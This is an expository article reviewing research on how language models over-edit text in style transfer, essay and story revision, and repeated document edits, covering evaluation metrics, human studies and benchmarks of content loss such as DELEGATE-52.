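| *hey*, *gonna be*, *tmrw* | *Hello*, *I will be*, *tomorrow* | Yes |
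| *like 20 min* | *20 minutes* | No, it alters a claim by making an estimate exact |
| *trains are a mess* | *a signal failure* | No, it adds a cause |
| *again* | – | No, it drops the claim that this has happened before |
| – | *I will make up the time* | No, it adds a promise |

A faithful version would be *Hello, I will be about 20 minutes late tomorrow, as there are problems with the trains again.* It keeps only six of the original 13 words but means the same thing.

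Both versions supply the missing *I*, which is safe here. Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Casual as an Anchor* that informal sentences often leave out their subject or context, so a model has to guess what is missing. In one of their examples, GPT-4.1-nano turned *good god how old are you* into *One may wonder about the age of the individual in question*, which no longer addresses the question to anyone.

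Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, give a practical test: a rewrite changes a claim if any evidence could support one version but not the other. By this test, changing *like 20 min* to *20 minutes* changes the claim, because arriving 23 minutes late fits only the first version. Changing *our method* to *our fantastic method* does not. The test still leaves room for disagreement. The paper's guidelines allow *consistently outperforms* to become *arguably outperforms*, although a method that won only most of its comparisons would contradict *consistently*.

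In one study, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, rewrote claims from scientific papers under instructions to make only stylistic changes. Human judges found the meaning preserved in 74.5% of judgements when the model was asked to sound more convincing to reviewers, and in 78.1% when it was asked for a more cautious tone. The second figure excludes rewrites with a hedge just before a number or comparison, such as *roughly 30%* for *30%*, which made up 26.3% of the cautious rewrites. If all of these changed the meaning, the model preserved it only about 58% of the time (0.737 × 0.781). The rates also depend on the judge, since individual judges found a change in between 4.7% and 32.7% of cases.

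A request for caution allows some hedging of conclusions, but hardly of a measured percentage. A request for formality raises the same problem. Yu and colleagues treat hedges such as *it appears that* as a feature of formal English, but if the employee knows the trains are delayed, *it appears that the trains are delayed* presents a known fact as a suspicion.

### The three usual scores

Researchers usually score style transfer on three things:

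- **Attribute success:** how often the output has the requested style, usually according to a trained classifier.
- **Content preservation:** how much of the original meaning the output keeps.
- **Fluency:** how natural and grammatical the output is.

Measured success at changing a text's style depends heavily on how researchers define that style. GYAFC, a standard dataset, pairs informal sentences from Yahoo Answers with formal rewrites by people. Yu and colleagues found that a conventional classifier accepted 91.1% of its formal sentences as formal, but GPT-4o, given a stricter definition, accepted only 98 of a sample of 1,000. A model that follows the stricter definition has to change much more of the text, so researchers need to decide how formal the result should be before they can call a rewrite excessive.

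### Measuring whether the content survived

The simplest way to measure content preservation is to score the output's word overlap with the input, for example with BLEU. Word overlap can favour the wrong output. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, give two positive versions of the headline *President of China lunches with Brazilian President*:

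- *The Great Presidents of China and Brazilian strengthen important ties over lunch.*
- *The President of China enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady.*

The second version has the wrong guest, but it keeps six of the original seven words, while the first keeps only three.

Embedding similarity allows for synonyms. A model converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a program compares the directions of the two vectors:

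cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical sentences get a preservation score of 1, but unrelated sentences can also score highly, especially if they share a topic. In an early study, *Style Transfer in Text* (2017), randomly paired positive and negative reviews had an average score of 0.863, so a high score can simply reflect that both texts are reviews.

A third approach checks entailment, that is, whether one sentence must be true if the other is. The check has to run in both directions, because a faithful rewrite contains "all and only" the information in the original, as *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (2021) puts it. In the train example:

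- The original does not entail *a signal failure*, so the forward check catches the addition.
- The rewrite does not entail *again*, so the backward check catches the omission.
- *Exactly 20 minutes* entails *about 20 minutes*, but not the other way round, so the forward check catches the alteration.

The Mutual Implication Score combines a model's predictions in both directions, from the original text to the rewrite and from the rewrite to the original. According to *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing* (2023), its correlation with human judgements of formality rewrites ranged from 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the dataset. The study separately checked whether important items such as names had survived.

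Entailment misses meaning that isn't a factual claim. Yu and colleagues cite a model that changed *No way im 5'4 and he's 6'2* to *I am 5'4 and he is 6'2*. Both versions give the same heights, so the rewrite should pass an entailment check, but it loses the speaker's surprise. A score of 100 is also an unrealistic target, since the human rewrites in GYAFC averaged only 83.08 out of 100 in *ICLEF* (2023).

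### How an unchanged copy games the scores

A system that copies its input preserves all the content but almost never achieves the requested style. Suppose its preservation score is 1.0 and its attribute success is 0.05, because a classifier mistakes a few of the originals for the target style. Researchers often combine such scores with a geometric mean:

√(1.0 × 0.05) = 0.22

A system that achieved the style 40% of the time and preserved 12% of the content would get the same score. Including a perfect fluency score raises the copy's overall score to 0.37, the cube root of 0.05.

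Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, tested copying the input as a baseline on GYAFC. It scored 5.2 for attribute success, 80.1 for similarity and 88.4 for fluency, with a geometric mean of 33.3. Similarity was below 100 because they compared the output with human rewrites instead of the input.

They also built a baseline that copied some sentences and replaced the rest with random formal ones. Its geometric mean of success and preservation was 58.9, slightly above two published systems at 58.7 and 58.5. A simplified version shows why it scored well. If a system copies half the sentences and replaces the other half with unrelated formal text, its average success and preservation are both about 0.5, and so is their geometric mean, even though no single sentence is both formal and faithful.

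The remedy is to multiply the scores for each sentence before averaging:

J = average of (success × similarity × fluency) over all sentences

Each sentence gets a 0 or 1 for success and for fluency, so a copy that keeps the old style scores 0 however faithful it is. On J, the copying system fell to 4.2 and the mixed baseline to 7.3, while the published systems scored 20.0 and 18.6. Only 3 of the 23 papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed combined scores sentence by sentence. J can still miss over-editing, because one invented detail in a formal, fluent sentence may barely lower its similarity score.

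Copying still affects results. Yu and colleagues trained T5-large, an older and smaller model, on GYAFC. Judges found the meaning preserved in 87.5% of the outputs they assessed, but the model mostly copied its input or barely changed it, and its accuracy in reaching the requested formality was only 29%. Training it on the researchers' own dataset, which has larger differences in formality, raised accuracy to 46.5% but lowered preservation to 69%. GPT-4.1-nano, by contrast, improved on both measures, with accuracy rising from 48% to 90% and preservation from 81% to 85%.

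### Whether sentiment can change without the content

Many style transfer studies ask a system to make a negative review positive. But changing *The soup was awful* to *The soup was delicious* reverses the writer's opinion, which was most of the content. If sentiment is part of meaning, a system cannot change the sentiment and keep the meaning. Some methods avoid this problem by assuming that each word carries either style or content, as *Text Style Transfer* (2024) notes, but a word like *awful* carries both.

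One reply is that the contradiction comes from a faulty definition of the task. Krishna and colleagues call such changes "attribute transfer" and reserve "style transfer" for paraphrases of the original. *Style-transfer and Paraphrase* (2020) adds that mixing the two leads to systematic errors in judging similarity. Pauli and colleagues group both together but require a system to preserve only the content unrelated to the requested change.

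Their definition is more useful for studying over-editing. A user who asks for a positive review has asked for the opinion to change, so *delicious* is a requested change, but praise for the waiter would not be. The boundary can still be unclear, because any positive version of the neutral headline about the presidents has to add some evaluation. *Enjoy lunch* would be enough, whereas *strengthen important ties* also adds a diplomatic result.

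Sentiment can also shift when nobody asks for it. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o change the formality of texts from several domains and used a classifier to compare their sentiment before and after. The share of cases with a shift ranged from 14% for general text to 24.5% for social media and chat. Some of these shifts may be classifier errors, since slang and punctuation can affect the classification.

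### Do the scores agree with people?

Pauli and colleagues suspected that similarity scores looked reliable only because of the texts used to test them. In ordinary system output, rewrites that preserve the content also tend to stay close to the original wording. The team therefore built 500 test cases, including some that changed the style a lot but kept the content intact and others that changed the style less but contained a deliberate error. Crowd workers rated how well each rewrite preserved the content.

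*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compares scores with human ratings of actual outputs, mostly from language models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The table shows how well the scores correlate with human ratings of content preservation. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words in context.

| Measure | Ordinary outputs (Pauli and colleagues) | Built cases (Pauli and colleagues) | English sentiment (Mukherjee and colleagues) | English detoxification (Mukherjee and colleagues) |
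|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU against the input | 0.57 | −0.17 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Language model as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The judge was Llama 3 70B in the first study and GPT-4 in the second. On the constructed cases, the judge was the only measure in the table that reliably distinguished a change of style from a change of content. These cases are deliberately difficult, and GPT-4o-mini generated 400 of them, so they don't show how often similarity scores fail in practice. But they resemble the over-edits that matter most, where one detail is wrong in a mostly faithful text. In the second study, the judge did worse than cosine similarity on sentiment, so a language model isn't always the better choice.

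More recent evaluations concern authorship style transfer, in which a system imitates a particular writer. In *AuthorMix* (2026), the Mutual Implication Score correlated with human ratings of meaning at 0.47, but the automatic style score correlated with ratings of style at only 0.10, which is not statistically significant. The raters also agreed very little with one another about style, so the low correlation may reflect the difficulty of judging style as much as a flaw in the automatic score.

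*HyperStyler* (2026) reports human ratings for GPT-5.4 and several other systems. Annotators chose whether the output or the source was closer to the target author's style and rated how similar the two were in content.

| System | Style fidelity | Content similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ParaGuide | 0.44 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.59 | 1.07 |
| HyperStyler | 0.61 | 1.15 |

ParaGuide preserved content best but imitated style worst. GPT-5.4 scored close to ParaGuide on both measures, so GPT-5.4's high content score is partly a result of how little it imitated the style. HyperStyler, a specialised system, imitated style much better, with only slightly lower content similarity.

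### Training a model to make human-like edits

Researchers can also use these scores to train models. In April 2026, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth published *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a model to make online arguments more appropriate, for example by removing insults or clarifying the reasoning. The model would suggest separate edits, and the writer could accept or reject each one.

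They trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. Every edit had to pass three checks:

- **Similarity:** the embeddings of the sentence before and after the edit had to be close enough, with a threshold based on human edits.
- **Fluency:** a classifier had to find that the edit did not make the sentence less fluent.
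- **Pattern conformity:** the sequence of kept, deleted, added and substituted words had to resemble human editing. A small model trained on revisions to Wikipedia, scientific papers and news articles judged this.

The reward was an equally weighted average of two parts:

R = 0.5 × appropriateness of the edited argument + 0.5 × share of edits that pass

For the first part of the reward, the program applied only the edits that passed, so edits that failed a check could not raise the appropriateness score. If three of four edits passed and the resulting argument scored 0.6 for appropriateness, the reward would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.675.

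The main baselines were earlier systems that rewrote the whole argument. Their training rewarded appropriateness and overall similarity in different proportions. The researchers also tested Llama before training, Llama trained only for appropriateness, and OpenAI's GPT-5 with a prompt. The table gives results for 225 inappropriate arguments.

| System | Edits that pass all three checks | Similarity to original (BERTScore) | Arguments made appropriate |
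|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rewriter, equal weights | 23.3% | 0.44 | 55.1% |
| Llama before training | 54.3% | 0.71 | 40.4% |
| Llama, appropriateness only | 31.6% | 0.33 | 89.8% |
| Llama, full reward | 66.9% | 0.74 | 42.2% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 61.8% | 0.63 | 61.8% |

Training for appropriateness alone more than doubled the share of arguments that became appropriate, but more than halved their similarity to the originals. The full reward prevented this loss of similarity, but it made barely more arguments appropriate than the untrained model did. The same classifiers produced both the reward and the test results, which favours the trained models. Pattern conformity may matter less than the other checks. Removing it from the reward raised the share of edits passing all three checks to 70.9%, but reduced the number of passing edits from 1,221 to 996.

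The earlier rewriter made some edits that the similarity check is meant to prevent. For example, it replaced *This is no different* with a sentence claiming that the government requires health screening for women who run for office. A good edit in the same study changed *should not mix* to *should remain separate* in a sentence about marriage and government.

Three native speakers rated individual edits from 1 to 5. For similarity, they gave the fully trained model an average of 4.41, the untrained model 4.29 and the earlier rewriter 3.13. The fully trained model improved significantly on the untrained model only in fluency.

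The researchers then fed the trained model's output back into it for a total of 11 rounds. The share of appropriate arguments rose from 42.2% to 66.2%, while similarity to the original fell from 0.74 to 0.50. Each edit stayed fairly close to the sentence it changed, but the small differences added up. Ziegenbein and colleagues describe this as a drift in meaning. Yet when people compared versions for overall quality, they ranked the 11-round version first 82% of the time and the single-round version first 9% of the time.

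Some of the drop in similarity must come from requested changes, since an abusive argument can't be made appropriate without changing its wording. The judges' preference for the rewritten arguments doesn't show that the other changes were requested.

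## What happens to an author's own prose

People often ask language models to revise personal writing, such as an essay or a story about their own life, and the revision can lose the author's way of writing as well as the content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai et al., 2026) measured such changes in argumentative essays, and *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) measured them in personal stories. In both studies, the models made the prose more formal and less personal, but not all of that change counts as over-editing.

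### Essays about self-driving cars

Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars from a corpus described in *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022). The writers, mostly university students, wrote them before ChatGPT existed. Each writer produced a draft, received an expert's comments on its strengths and weaknesses, and revised it. The corpus therefore shows how people changed their own drafts without a language model.

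Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to three small models: Claude Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. They tried each of five instructions with and without the expert's comments.

| Name of the condition | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar word count |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
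| Expansion | Add detail and depth |

The "minimal" prompt is misleadingly named. It asks for a rewrite and limits only the length, so large changes in that condition do not show that models ignore requests for small edits. Only the grammar prompt restricts the kind of change.

The researchers compared vocabulary using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two texts differ in how often they use each word and is 0 if the frequencies are identical. The authors' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku averaged 0.48 when it made general revisions with the expert's comments, and GPT-5 mini's divergence was nearly three times the human level.

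The models also changed the mix of word types far more than the authors did:

| | Authors' revisions | Models, general | Models, "minimal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% change | 40–60% fewer | 31–56% fewer |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% change | 57–90% more | 40–87% more |

Abdulhai and colleagues turned each essay into an embedding and plotted how it moved between drafts. The writers' own revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards supporting self-driving cars.

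Comparing the models with the human authors needs some care, because the authors revised content as well as wording. Kashefi and colleagues' annotators classed 997 of the 1,627 sentence-level revisions between the first two drafts as changes of content, such as new claims or reasons, and the average essay grew from 516 to 568 words. The authors often changed their arguments but kept most of their vocabulary, whereas the models replaced much of it. A low divergence score therefore doesn't mean that an author didn't change the argument.

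### A changed conclusion

One essay begins with a road accident that injured friends of the writer's roommate. The writer lists some benefits of self-driving cars but ends up wary of them and unwilling to buy one. In their own second draft, the writer opposes the cars more firmly, arguing that society should not popularise them, partly because they would eliminate jobs.

GPT-5 mini's general revision changed the essay in the opposite direction. Its conclusion reads "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology", although the writer still wouldn't buy such a car yet. It also attributes the accident partly to impaired judgment and a lapse of attention, while the original mentions only a windy and slippery road.

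A model asked to revise an essay has some freedom to sharpen the argument, and an expert's comments may encourage that. But neither the request nor the comments justify suggesting that a real driver was impaired.

The same model's grammar edit kept the writer's opposition but changed more than grammar. It turned the writer's statement that self-driving cars *would be electric* into the conditional *if self-driving cars are electric*, and it added a closing sentence about risks and uncertainties. These changes are smaller than a reversed conclusion, but they are clearer cases of over-editing because the request was so narrow.

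### Grammar edits with and without feedback

Abdulhai and colleagues write in their summary that models significantly alter meaning even when asked only for grammar edits, but the prompts behind that claim also included the expert's comments. One such comment in the corpus says that an essay's "sequence of ideas is inconsistent". A model given both this comment and a request to fix grammar has conflicting instructions, and it could reasonably reorganise the essay.

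The results without comments are therefore a better test of over-editing. The table shows how much the essays changed, as measured with two embedding models. Scores from different embedding models are not comparable.

| Embedding model | Request | Expert's comments | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Grammar | No | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Gemini | Grammar | Yes | 0.033 | 0.042 |
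| MiniLM | Grammar | No | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| MiniLM | Rewrite at similar length | No | 0.347 | 0.240 |

Adding the comments roughly tripled how far a grammar edit shifted the essays. Without comments, a grammar edit by Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted them only about a ninth as far as a rewrite did, and one by GPT-5 mini about a fifth as far. The models distinguished between the two requests, and much of the shift in the grammar condition probably came from the comments.

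Comments had the opposite effect on general revisions, where the model changed the emotional tone less when it had them. Comments may give the model some direction in an open-ended revision but widen the scope of a narrow one.

The small embedding shifts without comments don't prove that the meaning survived. Changing *would be electric* to *if self-driving cars are electric* alters a claim but would barely move the embedding of a 500-word essay. The study also used only small models, so it can't show how larger ones would handle the same grammar request.

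### Three hundred personal stories

Van Nuenen tested larger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The texts were 300 first-person stories averaging 244 words, drawn from sources that include Reddit posts, oral histories and written recollections. Each model rewrote every story under three prompts, which gave 2,700 rewrites. The prompts asked the model to:

- improve the story while preserving its meaning
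- improve the story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone
- rewrite the story.

Van Nuenen measured 13 markers of style, including punctuation, word choice and sentence length. Under the first prompt, each marker moved in the same direction for all three models. The table shows nine of them, averaged across the models.

| Marker | Change after "improve" |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% |
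| Commas | +67% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Word length | +8.5% |
| Sentence length | +7% |
| Function words (such as *the* and *of*) | −8% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Contractions | −31% |

The increase in dashes looks large partly because the originals had so few, but the share of texts with at least one dash still rose from 26% to 72%. In one story about a breakup, GPT-5.4 changed *I can't stop crying* to *I cannot stop crying*, which means the same but sounds more composed.

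To compare markers measured in different units, van Nuenen used Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The next table gives the average size of *d* across the 13 markers, ignoring direction.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve and keep the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
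| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%, but in 85% of cases a marker still moved in the same direction as it did without that request. The exceptions were contractions and sentence length for GPT-5.4 and Claude, which slightly increased contractions and shortened sentences. Adding contractions the author didn't use also departs from the author's voice.

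The voice prompt reduced the effects on emotion words and word length by about 55%, but those on first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen suggests that users can limit what a model adds more easily than what it removes.

### How much of the voice survives

If a rewrite kept enough of the author's habits, a program could match it to its original by style alone. Van Nuenen tried this with the versions from the first prompt, comparing each with all 300 originals. The program found the right original for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. The stories are short and the test is difficult, so a friend of the author might still recognise the voice in a rewrite that the program failed to match.

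The rewritten stories also became more alike. Under the first prompt, Claude reduced the variation between stories in 78% of 58 stylistic features. When asked to preserve each author's voice, it reduced the variation in 95% of them. Claude changed the average story less under the voice prompt, but its versions resembled one another more. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did not show the same sharp increase in similarity.

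Despite their larger vocabulary, all three models' rewrites were more predictable than the originals, as measured by how easily GPT-2, an older language model, could predict the next words. The effect was largest for GPT-5.4, even though that model changed the style markers least.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) report in a review of related work, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. They connect this decline with the use of language models, which also makes an author's personality or background harder to infer from a text.

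### What the stories' authors didn't ask for

Anyone who prompts a model to "improve" or "rewrite" a text is requesting change, so longer words and extra commas are not over-edits in themselves. A request to rewrite covers almost any new wording, but not new facts, opinions or feelings. The "improve" prompt also includes an instruction to keep the meaning the same.

Only the voice prompt calls for preserving style, so the average effect of 0.76 under that prompt is van Nuenen's best evidence of over-editing. That effect still includes some requested change, because the prompt also calls for improvement. No human editors worked from the same prompt, so we can't tell how much a careful person would have changed. But it is hard to see why improving a story about oneself should require fewer uses of *I* and *my*.

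Added feelings are a clearer case. In one story, the writer messages a stranger who has changed their online name to "disgusting trash", and feels "nothing but the purest form of happiness" after cheering them up. Claude had instructions to preserve the voice and emotional tone, but it added *Something inside me shifted* and described the happiness as *Not proud, not accomplished*. The writer never said they didn't feel proud. Van Nuenen chose examples with large effects, so most rewrites are probably less extreme.

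### Whether the meaning changed too

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models alter what writers mean, while van Nuenen concludes that they mainly alter form. Both studies used embeddings, including the same MiniLM model, but they compared the results with different things, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

Van Nuenen measured the cosine similarity between each story and its rewrite. It averaged 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Abdulhai and colleagues asked whether models changed essays more than their authors had when revising them. A model's rewrite can be much more similar to the original essay than an unrelated text is, and still differ from it more than the author's own revision does.

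As with other similarity scores, neither comparison shows whether individual claims survived.

The type of text matters as well. An argumentative essay has a position that a model can reverse in a few words. In a personal story, the events may stay the same while the narrator's attitude to them changes. Van Nuenen found signs of this under the first prompt:

| Feature of the narration | *d*, improve | *d*, improve and keep the voice |
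|---|---|---|
| Clauses about actions or perceptions | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Causal links (such as *because*) | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| Hindsight (such as *looking back*) | +0.49 | +0.33 |
| Abstract nouns (such as *realization*) | +0.58 | +0.14 |

These shifts are small to medium, but they affect meaning as well as form. If someone writes about a breakup while still going through it, added hindsight suggests they have come to terms with it. The voice prompt almost eliminated the loss of action, but the narrators still explained less and looked back more.

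The studies give strong evidence that open-ended revision changes style. Their examples show that it sometimes changes meaning too, but the evidence about how often is weaker. Ziegenbein and colleagues, who studied online arguments, also observed that models tend to make scattered edits that change the meaning, while people make self-contained edits that preserve it. Researchers would need to check the claims in each text one by one to find out how often revision changes the meaning of essays and stories.

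### Whether writers notice

Writers don't always notice a model's style in their own text. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied 81 people writing texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. The participants wrote some alone. For others, they gave OpenAI's o4-mini a list of details and edited its draft until it reflected their personal style.

Editing brought the drafts closer to the participants' unassisted writing, according to an automatic measure of style. But the edited texts remained closer to the model's style than to the participants' own. The participants rated the edited texts as representing their style just as well as the texts they had written alone.

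This could mean that people overlook traces of the model, or that the measure picks up features they don't consider part of their voice. Van Nuenen likewise acknowledges that readers may not notice all the changes in the stories. Participants in Baumler and colleagues' study also started from a model's draft, so they had no wording of their own to compare it with.

A larger study did give writers that comparison. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating of the proposal. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor.

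Other people read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On scales from 0 to 100, the models' versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their politics. The distortion was smaller, but still present, when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from. Across 20 such scales, the average difference was 6.0 points when the model had to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 when it had to "rewrite" it, compared with 10.5 when it had only a rating.

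### Whether writers mind

In the same study, writers preferred the model's version to their own in 63% of cases and their own in 16%. They had already written a paragraph, so they weren't choosing the model's version just to save effort. Just over half of those who preferred the model's version said it reflected their opinion better.

Someone who struggles to express an opinion may recognise it in a model's wording, which is a serious argument against treating every unrequested change as a harm. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors in scientific writing also rated AI-written abstracts as more readable than human-written ones, with average ratings of 73 and 68.

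When Röttger and colleagues asked writers how acceptable various changes would be, the writers gave clearer writing an average of 81 out of 100 and more extreme political stances only 35. But they often accepted paragraphs from models that tended to produce both.

Röttger and colleagues tested whether writers were unaware of the problem. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw a warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, among other effects. The warnings did not reliably change how often writers edited the text or preferred the model's version, so the researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. However, a general warning doesn't show writers which sentences have changed, so some may still have missed the changes in their own paragraphs.

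Another follow-up suggests that writers like some of the changes that come with the distortion. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the added extremity. Generating several versions and keeping the one with the least predicted distortion reduced it by about 55%. But the share of writers who preferred the model's version then fell from 59% to 49%, probably because the selected versions also made them seem less clear and confident. The models in this experiment wrote from bullet points, so the trade-off may differ when they edit finished prose.

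People can also be satisfied with writing that they feel has lost some of their voice. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, with or without access to a language model. Those who relied heavily on the model rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without access rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result. People who used the model only for information or advice gave ratings similar to those of people who wrote without it. The heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, so they may have differed from the other participants in other ways.

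How the writer and the tool divide the work also seems to matter. *PeerPen* (2026) studied an AI tool that helps people write supportive replies in online mental health communities. Participants who wrote first and then used the tool to revise described the process as collaborative. When the tool supplied the text, several felt more like proofreaders than authors, and many suggestions didn't sound like them. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), matching suggestions to the writer's style increased the use of AI-generated text by about five percentage points and made writers feel more ownership of the result.

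## Omission and drift in long documents

In one test, an AI agent called WorkBuddy had to change a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance. It changed the deadline but dropped the condition that the invoice had to be compliant. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) counts this as a failure, although a check of the deadline alone would pass. The omission is silent because the remaining text reads well and nothing in it shows that a condition is missing.

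The essays and stories in the previous section were at most a few pages long, so their authors could reread them. Few people compare two versions of a 40-page report line by line, yet the more passages a model regenerates, the more likely it is to drop, shorten or alter something.

### Changing a document and changing it back

To measure such losses directly, researchers need to know what the correct edited document looks like. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoid this need by using pairs of edits that undo each other. In one pair, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, it ends up with the original accounts. Some edits, such as reordering sections, can't normally be undone, so the model is told to record the original order in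 a separate file.

Each pair of edits is a round trip, in which the second edit reverses the first. The two edits take place in separate sessions, so the model has no access to the original during the second.

The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including accounts, recipes, subtitles, crystallography files and weaving patterns. Each of its 310 test environments contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, several pairs of edits, and some related files that the edits don't require. Nineteen models each made ten round trips (20 edits) per document, always continuing from their own latest version.

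For each kind of document, the researchers wrote a program that breaks the text into parts and compares them with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing *200 g* of butter to *0.2 kg* makes no difference, but changing it to *800 g* lowers the score. The table shows the average scores for seven of the models, where 100 means that all the content was preserved.

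| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content. Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for a kind of document if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard for 11 of the 52 kinds. Python code was the only kind for which most models met it. In a separate analysis of single round trips, GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse on documents that were mostly ordinary prose than on repetitive, highly structured ones.

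These scores may already understate what current models can do. OpenAI's best score rose from about 15 to 72 in the 16 months between the tested version of GPT-4o (November 2024) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026).

### How the losses add up

GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. It lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip and only 0.8% of what remained in the last. If it had lost 5.7% every time, it would have kept about 56% after ten (0.943 to the power of 10).

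That doesn't mean the model became more careful, because most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later round trips repeated earlier ones, which does less damage. On a smaller set of documents, GPT-5.4's score fell from 94.0 to 87.1 when it repeated a single pair of edits ten times, but from 94.7 to 66.9 when the edits varied. One likely reason is that repeating an edit can't destroy a detail it has already destroyed.

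Averaging over many documents also makes the loss appear to slow down. Suppose that 70% of documents survive every round trip intact, while the other 30% keep only 81% of their content each time. The average is 94.3% after one round trip and about 74% after ten, which is close to the observed result. Each group's rate of loss stays constant, but the average falls more slowly because the second group has less content left to lose each time. These proportions are invented, but GPT-5.4's results were similarly uneven. In 45% of its runs, it never lost 10 points or more in a single round trip.

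Assuming a constant rate therefore overstates the eventual loss, but a short test doesn't show by how much. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly the same score after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20. The loss also continues after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 when the test was extended to 100.

### Sudden failures

Most of the loss in DELEGATE-52 was sudden. Drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip accounted for 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss, and for 80% to 98% across all the models. Researchers often describe the effect of repeated rewriting as gradual drift instead. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), for example, reports that small changes in phrasing and fact accumulate when a model repeatedly processes its own output, such as when it translates a news article into Thai and back.

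Stronger models had fewer of these large failures, and had them later. After 20 edits, at least one had occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 55% of GPT-5.4's and 96% of GPT-4o's. Someone who finds a model's first few edits clean could easily stop checking before the first large failure.

However, the scoring programs largely ignore rewording that preserves the content, so they would hardly detect the gradual changes of style that van Nuenen measured in personal stories. The result shows that models lose or alter facts in bursts, but a document's wording may still drift steadily between those bursts.

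### From deleting to altering

To find out what kind of damage the models did, Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as the steps in a recipe or the entries in a set of accounts. They then split the loss into two parts:

- Deletion = 1 − share of the original number of elements still present
- Corruption = share still present − score

If a document had 20 entries and the output has 18, with a score of 0.75, deletion accounts for 0.10 of the loss and corruption for 0.15.

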